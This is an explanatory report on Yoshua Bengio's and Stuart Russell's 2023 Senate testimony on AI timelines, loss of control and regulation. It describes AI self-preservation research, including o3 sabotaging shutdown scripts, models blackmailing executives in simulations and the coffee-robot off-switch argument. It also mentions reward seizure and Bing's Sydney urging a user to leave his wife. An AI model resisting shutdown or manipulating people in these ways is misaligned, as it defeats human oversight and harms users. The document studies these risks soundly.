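# Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell's July 2023 Senate testimony on AI risk

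## What was the hearing, and how near did the witnesses say human-level AI was?

On 25 July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had spent their careers on artificial intelligence, testified about its dangers before a US Senate subcommittee. They said that machines able to match people at most kinds of thinking might be far nearer than researchers had long assumed, that people could lose control of them, and that governments should act before that happened. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also testified.

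### The setting

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They had already held two hearings on AI. Blumenthal opened this one by asking for material to use in writing enforceable laws, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

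OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight months earlier, and the White House had just made its first major response. On 21 July, four days before the hearing, it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the law firm WilmerHale described in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Some called for outside oversight of commercial systems, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Blumenthal thanked the president for the commitments, then immediately called them unspecific and unenforceable.

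Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, a large academic institute for AI research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* ranks him as the most cited scientist alive. Russell teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In a January 2026 interview, Tech Europe's *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, he recalled that the first edition already ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" Amodei was the only one of the three witnesses whose company sold the kind of system under discussion.

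### What the witnesses meant by their terms

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* explains how large language models such as ChatGPT work. A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is; for example, "happy birthday" is common and "happy under" is not. The simplest kind counts pairs of words and generates text that hardly resembles English. A model that looks at the three preceding words produces passable grammar but no coherent theme. The 2023 version of ChatGPT looked back over about 3,000 words, using a circuit with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, which OpenAI had tuned on several hundred billion words of text. Two further rounds of training made it useful. It learned from conversations between paid people, one of whom played the machine, and from people's rankings of its answers.

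Russell defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension", and said sentience is not one of them. Bengio preferred the term "human-level AI", meaning systems comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet Bengio's definition years before it met Russell's, which matters when comparing their forecasts. Both expected superhuman AI, which clearly surpasses people on most cognitive tasks, to be possible after that.

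### Bengio's range

Bengio gave his fullest forecast in his written statement, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but now put it between a few years and a couple of decades away. In his spoken testimony, he gave the less precise range of "a few years or decades". He worried most about it arriving within five years, because he thought scientists, regulators and international bodies would most likely need much longer than that to prepare.

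Bengio changed his forecast mainly because ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He already knew the methods behind it and had helped to invent some of the principles, but he had not foreseen how much ability would come from applying them with far more data and computing power. He judged that the field had reached the milestone Alan Turing proposed in 1950, when it becomes hard to tell in a text conversation whether one is talking to a person or a machine. His surprise is a reasonable ground for widening a forecast but a weaker one for choosing any particular date, because being surprised by one jump in ability does not show someone how many more remain.

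Bengio said researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuitive intelligence, the fast and fluent kind, but still lacked parts of reasoning. He suspected from his own research that a breakthrough in reasoning could be close. He reported that Hinton believed researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients for human-level AI.

Drawing on an argument from Hinton, Bengio also expected machines built on principles like those of human intelligence to surpass people soon after matching them. A brain is confined to one ageing body, while a program can run on many connected computers at once, learn from different sources on each, and pool the results. People can also copy a program exactly, and it need never die. Within months, ChatGPT had taken in text that would fill tens of thousands of human lifetimes of daily reading. These advantages shorten the time between human-level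 and superhuman AI, but they do not affect when human-level AI will arrive. The short gap also made the forecast urgent for Bengio, who feared that a superhuman system might resist being switched off.

Bengio wrote that Hinton and LeCun shared his new range. For Hinton, this is consistent with Russell's testimony, which gave his revised estimate as 5 to 20 years, down from 30 to 50 or more. The claim is harder to reconcile with the reported views of LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Six weeks before the hearing, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun had dismissed an existential threat from AI as "preposterously ridiculous". Verdict reported that he used the same phrase about warnings that human-level AI was imminent, and gave his own estimate as years or perhaps even decades. That December, he still said that human-level AI was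 years off and that machines as clever as a cat or a dog were more likely to come first, according to PetaPixel's *Text-Based AI Won't Result in Human-Like Intelligence, Meta Exec Says* (2023).

Read literally, "years or perhaps even decades" overlaps with "a few years to a couple of decades". But the alarming part of Bengio's range was its near end, which LeCun was publicly ridiculing at the time. The senators could easily have come away thinking that the three prizewinners agreed more than they did. LeCun has since shortened his timeline somewhat, putting AGI several years away rather than decades in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. But at a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he still treated language models as essentially a dead end, and argued for systems that learn to predict the effects of their own actions.

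### Russell's missing pieces

Russell quoted estimates from Hinton and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but gave no range of his own. Hassabis had said he would not be surprised by something like AGI within the next decade. Russell added that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they used to think. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to be enough to reach it.

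Russell argued that language models were probably one piece of the puzzle of human-level AI, but that the shape of that piece was unknown. He pointed out that distinguished researchers disagreed about what the existing models were. A Microsoft team saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, while another team had derided such models as parrots. He also listed specific weaknesses, starting with the fact that a model had no memory except the text in front of it. It could not deliberate for long before answering, because each input passed through a fixed number of circuit layers, and this made complex plans difficult. It still made mistakes adding long numbers after seeing millions of examples and hundreds of explanations of the method. He also mentioned his own group's finding that an average player could beat a supposedly far-superhuman Go program by playing in an odd but legal style,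 which suggested that some apparent mastery was shallow.

From this Russell derived three conceptual advances that were still to come:

- a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world (ChatGPT had declared an elephant bigger than a cat and then, straight afterwards, that neither was bigger);
- learning and discovery that truly accumulate, as human science does;
- a way for a system to plan and manage its activity over long stretches of time.

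To show how far language models were from human-level AI, he used the example of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. People built it using physics accumulated over centuries, and he wrote that nobody had even the beginning of an idea of how a language model could do something similar. Core ideas existed for each of the three advances, mostly outside deep learning, but no one had combined them, and he thought it was very difficult to predict when anyone would.

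Russell thought human-level AI was still several ideas away, but he saw little safety in that, because a missing idea can turn up overnight. His example came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, was asked whether people might release the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years, and he called the idea "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about this in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, on which both reactors and atomic bombs depend.

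The story is weak evidence about timing, because it is a single case picked for being striking, and many breakthroughs that scientists expected have failed to come. Russell's argument rests more on the comparison he drew from it, that preparing too early leaves people with time to spare, while preparing too late may mean human extinction. That comparison holds only if early preparation has few downsides, which Hassabis, for one, doubts. He argued in October 2026 that laws written before anyone understands the technology will almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none, as the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His objection applies less to safety research than to detailed rules.

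### The $14 quadrillion estimate

Russell's second reason to distrust long forecasts was the money AGI could generate. He estimated that if AGI sustainably raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, world output would increase roughly tenfold, a gain with a net present value of about $14 quadrillion.

He did not show the calculation in his statement, but it is easy to reconstruct. World output in 2023 was about $100 trillion a year, so a tenfold rise adds about $900 trillion a year. Economists use a yearly discount rate to express how much less future money is worth than money now. The present value of a constant yearly sum that continues forever is that sum divided by the rate. For $900 trillion a year to be worth $14,000 trillion today, the rate must be about 6.4 per cent, which is an ordinary figure.

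The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Halving the discount rate doubles it to $28 quadrillion. If the rate stays the same but the extra income begins twenty years from now, the estimate falls to about $4 quadrillion. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the project and any chance that it ends in disaster. Bengio (2023) traced the calculation to Russell's 2019 book and called it plausible in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to a federal advisory committee nine days after the hearing.

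Russell cited an estimate that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023, around ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation over the same period. The exact value of AGI hardly matters to his argument, because $20 billion is tiny compared with even one per cent of his $14 quadrillion estimate. He called the prize a magnet that pulls harder as it gets closer. If so, past effort in AI is a poor guide to future effort, and forecasts that extrapolate from the past will tend to predict AGI too late.

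### How "a couple of years" got into the hearing

Summing up about halfway through the hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was not decades away. He added, "We're perhaps just a couple of years away," though none of them had testified to that.

The two-year figure came from Amodei's testimony about biological weapons. Some steps in making one require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts, and found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal applied the two-year figure to biological dangers, which was close to what Amodei meant, but he later applied it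 to superhuman AI. A system can help someone make a pathogen while falling well short of human level in most other respects, so Amodei's estimate is very little evidence of when superhuman AI will arrive.

In his reply, Amodei again separated biological risks from the risks of truly autonomous models. He said the first were likely in two to three years and the second would take longer, though perhaps not a lot longer. Bengio began by agreeing with the senator, but then said it could be a few years or a couple of decades because nobody can predict research. Russell, who spoke third, did not address the date. In his August submission, Bengio gave one to three years for direct threats from misuse and "maybe" as little as five for loss of control.

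### The forecasts in late 2026

Bengio's five-year mark is July 2028 and his range ends in about 2043, so events cannot yet have proved him wrong. His remark about reasoning has held up. Within about two years of the hearing, developers were training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which removed much of the weakness he had named.

It also removed much of Russell's list. Current systems add long numbers correctly by writing out the steps or calling a calculator. The fixed number of layers still limits what a model can compute for each word, but a model that writes thousands of words of working, and rereads them as it goes, uses those layers thousands of times. Russell had noted that a model's only memory was the text it wrote for itself, and developers later had models use that text to reason.

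Planning has also improved, though less completely. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggle to run a business. The breakthrough weakens the LIGO argument, at least for discoveries that need no laboratory. Of the items on Russell's list, cumulative learning seems to have held up best. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still maintains that models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less useful at work.

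It is hard to say whether this refutes Russell's broader claim about scaling. Developers did scale up, but they also added new kinds of training and gave models tools, so both camps can cite the result as support. Russell had warned in 2023 against taking comfort from the weaknesses, because many groups were already working around them. His position has barely changed since. On a podcast in February 2026, he said that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and that scaling had only disguised the limits of the present approach, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). He still gives no date for AGI, and his own story about Szilard is a good reason not to assume that several breakthroughs would take a long time.

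Bengio's most recent figures appear to be from 2025, and they concern danger, not human-level AI. *'Godfather of AI' warns again*, in The Independent, reported that he expected major risks within five to ten years and wanted people to feel the urgency "in case it's just three". Three years from then would again be 2028. By September 2026 he was saying that humanity is already "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

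Hassabis, whose "next decade" Russell had quoted, now expects AGI in two to three years, having said three to five earlier in 2026, according to Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. He defines AGI demandingly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He also runs a company that is trying to build it, which is some reason to discount his date, though perhaps not a strong one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while independent experts and professional forecasters had mostly expected too little progress.

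People who follow the question closely still disagree widely about the near end of Bengio's range. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. That standard is more demanding than Bengio's, and the deadline is a few months later than the near end of his range. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which also falls within the range.

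## How did Bengio think control could be lost, and what did he ask governments to do?

Bengio feared an early arrival of superhuman AI because he thought its makers could lose control of it through an ordinary engineering failure. In his account, a highly skilled machine with a slightly wrong goal could end up working against people without hating them or feeling anything at all.

### From a loose contract to a fight over the off switch

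In his written statement, Bengio separated a system's goals from its competence at reaching them. He compared the goals to a contract and the competence to the contractor's skill, since hiring a more skilful contractor does not improve a bad contract. A model that summarises reports will produce disinformation if someone changes the instruction. A program called AutoGPT had also shown how easily people could turn a chatbot into a system that acted on the internet by itself.

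Some critics reply that intelligence and goals cannot be separated so neatly. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he posted a month before the hearing, Bengio granted that people cannot easily replace their compassion with another goal. But he wrote that some people ignore it, and that researchers routinely give learning machines new goals. His argument requires only that making a system more capable does not by itself make its goals good.

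A contract cannot cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Bengio argued that anyone who writes a goal for an AI system faces the same difficulty, which researchers call the alignment problem. Improving the system's understanding of what people intend does not solve the problem, because a contractor may know exactly what the client meant and exploit the wording anyway.

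The analogy slightly understates the problem, since a client at least knows what the contract says. Developers of large models reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour. In *Written Statement*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, Bengio (2023) pointed out that developers cannot verify which goals this leaves in the system. One possibility he raised was that a system would pursue the reward itself, and take control from its operators so that it could give itself the reward.

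Lawmakers usually close a loophole after someone has used it. Bengio thought this approach would fail with very capable AI systems, because each loophole might cause irreparable harm before anyone discovered it, and people might get only a few chances to set a superhuman AI's goals correctly.

A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so a good plan for almost any task includes staying on. Bengio called this equivalent to a survival objective. If a person then tries to switch the system off, its plan conflicts with the person's wishes. He argued that nobody could guarantee that a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account would be unable to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or trading, and pay people to do physical work. Requiring such a guarantee is sensible when licensing a reactor, but the lack of one does not establish how likely any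 of this is.

Loss of control was one of three scenarios in Bengio's statement. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, such as making a bioweapon. In accidental harm, the system fails someone who meant well. For example, a lending program learns the bias in its data and turns down people of colour, or an officer trusts a computer's faulty advice during a nuclear alert. In loss of control, the system acts against everyone, including its operator. A person could cause this on purpose by telling a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio wrote in December that doing so should be a crime, and that some AI researchers openly wanted machines to replace humanity.

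### Does anyone have to build in a survival drive?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the main objection in 2019. They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate, any more than horns do, and that engineers need not copy the drives evolution gave people. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online exchange in which Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

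Russell's robot has a button that disables the one person who might switch it off. If getting the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a chance *p* of switching the robot off first, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average, while pressing the button is worth 1. The robot's best plan is therefore to press the button, however small *p* is, even if it has no survival instinct.

LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Zador added that attacking people invites retaliation. Both points amount to a penalty *c* for pressing the button, which makes pressing it worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *c*. Russell is right about his own robot, for which *c* is zero, and LeCun is right that designers can raise *c*. They disagree about whether designers can set it high enough for every situation a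 very capable machine might meet, which is the same problem as the incomplete contract. Bengio, who moderated, saw the disagreement in much the same way, and suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem but Russell would not.

By 2023 Bengio had come to agree with Russell. His FAQ answered the objection that AI would have no survival goal unless someone programmed one. He replied that nobody can rule out someone doing so, and that the goal may also emerge as a means to other goals. He accepted that people might instead build AI as a pure tool, with no goals at all, but said that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

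We cannot tell from theory how strong the pull towards survival is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who found that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but would not guarantee that it did either. Measuring the bias requires experiments.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the most direct test in 2025. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the figures. Palisade set models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. Palisade later clarified the instruction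 and gave it priority over all others, which reduced the resistance but did not end it in most models.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in a simulated company email system. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down later that day. Most models turned to blackmail, corporate spying or similar acts after the experimenters had removed milder options. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, counts the result as weak evidence for self-preservation because harmful action was the only way left to protect the goal, and because models sometimes reasoned from the company's interests instead of their own.

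The objection about the company's interests weakens the idea of a survival instinct more than it weakens Bengio's claim, which was only that staying on is useful for achieving other goals. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task fits his description. The lack of alternatives is a more serious problem, because the experiment measured what models do in that situation, not how often they will face it.

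In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid melodramatic scenarios by giving AI agents realistic, low-stakes tasks at a computer's command line. They tested eight variants, changing such things as how clear the instructions were, whether there was monitoring and whether the agents could still reach the goal honestly. After adjustment, they counted self-preservation or similarly useful rule-breaking in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1 per cent.

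Ordinary training may strengthen the tendency without anyone intending it. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). But the models stated these preferences in answers to a questionnaire, which are poor evidence of a motive.

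LeCun and Zador's view that such behaviour appears only if someone designs it in now looks wrong, because there is no sign that OpenAI meant o3 to sabotage shutdown scripts. LeCun's confidence in simple safeguards has held up better, since one instruction removed about nine-tenths of o3's resistance. The evidence is stronger for the earlier steps of Bengio's argument than for the last one. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. That paper appeared in January, and agents have become considerably more capable since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio was still warning of machines with "preservation goals".

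### Four conditions and a factor of 100

Bengio told the senators that an AI system can do major harm only under certain conditions, which he grouped into four factors. Governments could act on each of them:

- Access covers who can use or alter a powerful system. He proposed licences, and noted that very few people may fly passenger jets.
- Alignment is whether the system does what its operators and society intend. He wanted a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe.
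- Raw intellectual power depends on algorithms, computing power and data. He would make developers register any advanced system whose training used more than a set amount of computing.
- Scope of action is what the system can affect, directly or through people. He would limit highly capable systems' use of the internet and of specialised tools.

Developers have mostly expanded their systems' scope of action rather than limiting it, by selling agents built to act online. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Bengio had said this method might produce unplanned goals, and had suggested strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems trained this way until there was clear evidence that they were safe.

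Bengio told Blumenthal that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He attributed the number to his own calculations, but his written statement contains none.

As an illustration only, suppose that the probability is the product of four independent numbers, one for each factor. To cut it 100-fold by reducing each number equally, governments would have to cut each about 3.2-fold (the fourth root of 100). If they could not change one factor, the other three would each have to fall about 4.6-fold. The real factors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who evades licensing will probably skip the safety tests too, so the protections would tend to fail together.

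The nearest thing to a published calculation is a poll in Bengio's FAQ. It asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and its rules do not change much:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford;
- *B*: given *A*, someone will tell such a system to do something catastrophic;
- *C*: given *A*, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
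- *D*: existing defences will protect people even so.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). The middle term is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens. If every probability were one half, the risk would be about 19 per cent.

Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This depends on how likely each user is to cause a disaster. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Limiting access to a thousand people lowers it to about 0.1 per cent, roughly a 630-fold reduction. If each person's chance is one in 10,000, disaster is nearly certain with a million users, and the same limit lowers the chance only to about 10 per cent.

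If 1 per cent of the risk comes from people regulators cannot reach, even perfect control of everyone else reduces the total by at most a factor of 100. Bengio's figure therefore assumes that regulation can reach at least 99 per cent of the danger, which seems optimistic. He conceded at the hearing that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially where bad actors ignored the rules.

### A treaty and an agency like the nuclear one

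Bengio first asked for national and international regulation with mandatory standards, independent audits and criminal penalties for developing or releasing systems with dangerous capabilities. National regulators would enforce a global minimum, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that refused to adopt it. He also wanted a worldwide treaty and a UN agency above the national regulators, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In his December statement, he said developers should have to demonstrate safety before fully training a dangerous system, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine.

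Bengio wanted rules that could change quickly, and offered Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a model. Under it, Parliament would set broad objectives, and regulators would fill in and update the details. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

Bengio thought the treaty had to include China, because dangerous software crosses borders and someone who could not legally build a system in one country might build it in another. In his August submission, he made talks with China the immediate priority. He proposed that the two governments agree on standards for managing AI risks and promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's government and economy. Other countries would join later, and poorer ones would receive a share of AI's benefits in return for signing.

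The nuclear comparison has a weakness, because inspectors can look for uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. To address this, Bengio proposed tracking the most advanced models and the chips and data centres needed for training. Large data centres are hard to hide, so this could work as long as dangerous systems remain expensive to train.

No such agency exists. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can inspect a laboratory or block a model. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a Microsoft executive calling the Dialogue and similar forums "young mechanisms".

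Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. More than 100 researchers from 33 countries contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report informs governments without binding them, so it is closer to the UN's climate assessments than to nuclear inspection. Several governments, including those of Britain, Canada and Singapore, have set up safety institutes that study or test AI systems. The institutes divide some of the work. An adviser to Canada's institute said it was concentrating on synthetic content because similar organisations had given the subject too little attention.

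### As much for safety as for capability

Bengio's second request was for open research on AI safety. He said the world should spend at least as much on safeguarding its future as on making AI more capable.

Russell's figures suggest roughly what that would have meant in 2023, though his written and spoken versions differ. His written statement cited an estimate by the investor Ian Hogarth of $20 billion a quarter, or about $6.7 billion a month. He told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups. Yet both times he put the spending at about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine.

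The foundation had about $9.9 billion for the 2023 fiscal year, or $2.5 billion a quarter. The written figure is about eight times its quarterly budget and the spoken one about twelve times, so "about ten" is a fair round number. However, the quarter may have been unusual because Microsoft announced a multi-year investment in OpenAI that January, reportedly worth $10 billion, which alone could account for half of Hogarth's total.

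At $20 billion a quarter, matching capability spending would have cost $80 billion a year, about eight times the National Science Foundation's budget. Russell told the senators that no government agency could match that, and he preferred rules that would force companies to spend their own money on safety. Bengio was also open to this. When Hawley asked for his main recommendation, Bengio named both incentives for companies and direct investment in non-profit organisations.

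Safety funding has grown since then from a very low base. Russell wrote in 2023 that foundations and private individuals provided most of it. Britain had just given £100 million to the task force that became its safety institute, which Bengio praised as a good start. LawZero, the non-profit laboratory Bengio launched in June 2025, began with about $30 million in donations. The two sums together are less than 1 per cent of the $20 billion that Hogarth counted in one quarter, and spending on capability has risen greatly since.

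A precise worldwide ratio would need a clear line between safety and capability research, which is hard to draw. For instance, training on human feedback made ChatGPT less likely to help with bioweapons and also made it a better product. Companies under a parity rule would have a strong incentive to label such work as safety.

### A network of laboratories

Bengio's third request was for countermeasures, because he expected some rogue AI or criminal user to get past any regulation. Two months after the hearing, he set out the full plan in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023). Governments would fund a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, under an umbrella organisation with links to the UN. The laboratories would build safe AI systems that could defend people against dangerous ones.

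He ruled out companies because their investors would want growth, which can conflict with safety. For example, an AI system that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He also distrusted any single government, because if one democracy held the most powerful AI and then stopped being a democracy, everyone else would be at its mercy. With several countries involved, the others would have comparable systems if that happened or if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI. Separate teams would also try different approaches, which he thought important because nobody knew which would work.

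This part of the plan did not include China. At the hearing Bengio suggested starting with the G7, or with the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Safety rules work best when every country knows and follows them, but an attacker can study a published defence to learn what to get around. He therefore wanted much of the countermeasures research classified and shared only among trusted partners.

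The two parts of this policy are in tension, because Chinese officials would be negotiating safety rules with governments that were secretly building AI meant to outmatch any other. Bengio's plan would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance, but outsiders could not easily check that a secret laboratory was complying.

Bengio had once been warier of defensive AI. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that a machine designed to neutralise a rogue one would win, given similar computing power. Bengio, summing up, took Russell's worry to be that armed defenders could be misaligned too. In 2023, Bengio still warned the senators that this work must not create the danger it was meant to prevent.

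Governments have not built the network. LawZero is a single laboratory, and its starting money came from donors. Its research follows Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could monitor and restrain AI agents. Bengio (2025) described the proposal in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, shortly before LawZero's launch. In 2023, he had called such a goal-free tool an unsolved problem. He had also pointed out that anyone can write a simple program that asks such a system how to reach a goal and then carries out the answer, as AutoGPT did with ChatGPT, so governments would still have to control what people build around even a safe design.

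## What did Russell say AI systems must never do?

Russell wanted a short list of things no AI system may do, and a law that would remove from the market any system that did one of them. His proposals put the burden on companies. Bengio wanted governments to build defences against AI systems that had escaped control, and Russell supported that research.

### Goals that are wrong, and goals nobody knows

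Russell told the senators that he had spent most of the past decade on the question of how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. The problem starts with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine an objective and count it as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve that objective. A wrongly specified objective creates the same problem as Bengio's badly written contract. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

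His example was social media. Companies trained their recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks. An algorithm can do this by learning what people like, or by gradually changing people until they are easier to predict. Russell thought that users with extreme tastes were probably more predictable, so even an algorithm with no political bias could polarise its users. He presented this as established at the hearing, but his written statement was more careful. It cited theory and simulations, and added that nobody outside the companies could run the large experiments needed to test the claim. He had spent three years negotiating with one platform for access to data, but the platform backed out at the end.

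Language models pose a different difficulty because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write for a purpose, such as winning an argument, selling something or persuading someone to marry them. Russell expected a model to pick up these purposes as "modes", much as a model trained on several languages learns to keep the languages separate. Something in a conversation could then activate a mode, and the model would choose its words to achieve that mode's purpose.

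Russell pointed to a February 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. For pages, the chatbot declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife, although he kept trying to talk about things like garden rakes. The chatbot may have been pursuing a goal, or it may simply have continued a romantic script because that was the most likely next text. Russell's worry applies either way, because researchers could not look inside the model and tell which explanation was right.

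Russell's own research on what he calls assistance games offers a partial answer. Instead of getting a fixed objective, the machine has to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, and the machine cannot tell which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine first gives the person a chance to switch it off, and the person does so in the bad case, the average rises to 5. The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, which reverses the reasoning in Russell's coffee robot example. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain of the person's preferences, and it shrinks if the person often chooses badly. Russell wrote that the technology was far too immature for a law to require it.

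### Rules for systems nobody can classify

An ideal law would ban exactly the systems that threaten humanity, but Russell wrote that nobody knew how to define them or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Regulators can require an approved design for nuclear reactors, but they could not do the same for AI because no AI design came with reasonable guarantees. He compared existing methods, such as training on human feedback, to reactors that leak all the time and frequently explode.

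So he turned to behaviour. A regulator who cannot say which systems are safe can still name things that no acceptable system would do. Russell called such rules "necessary but not sufficient", since a system could obey all of them and still cause great harm. Providers would have to show that their systems complied, as makers of aircraft and medicines already do. (Food safety experts had assured him that even sandwiches faced far more regulation than AI.)

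He made four specific proposals aloud, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript:

- people have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine;
- no algorithm may decide to kill a human being, particularly one attached to nuclear weapons;
- a kill switch must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself;
- a system that breaks the rules must come off the market, whether it has defamed a real person or helped terrorists build a biological weapon.

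His written statement added that systems should not give guidance on chemical weapons or reveal secrets accidentally included in their training data, and that providers might face fines as well as recall. He took the kill switch from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy published in 2018. The switch would have to stop every copy of a system and anything active that the system had created, and the provider would have to demonstrate that it worked. Russell also wanted governments to license providers and register their systems. He did not think this had to be onerous, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

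Some of these rules would be hard to enforce. Russell told the senators that it is very hard to identify a short piece of machine-written text if someone wants to hide its origin. He suggested storing every model's output in encrypted form, so that platforms could check a text against the store. His simplest rule against killing was that no computer may control a physical device designed to cause physical harm, which, read literally, would outlaw guided missiles. He conceded that a general ban on autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, but saw a better chance of keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because the United States and China had both said AI should not make them.

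### Recall, and the word "never"

Russell proposed recalls to make companies spend their own money on safety. A company whose system broke a rule would have to withdraw it until the company could show that the system would never do so again. Because this could put the company out of business, it would have a strong reason to work out in advance how its systems operate, or to redesign them until it understood them. Amodei also supported recalls, for systems that pass safety tests but turn out to be dangerous.

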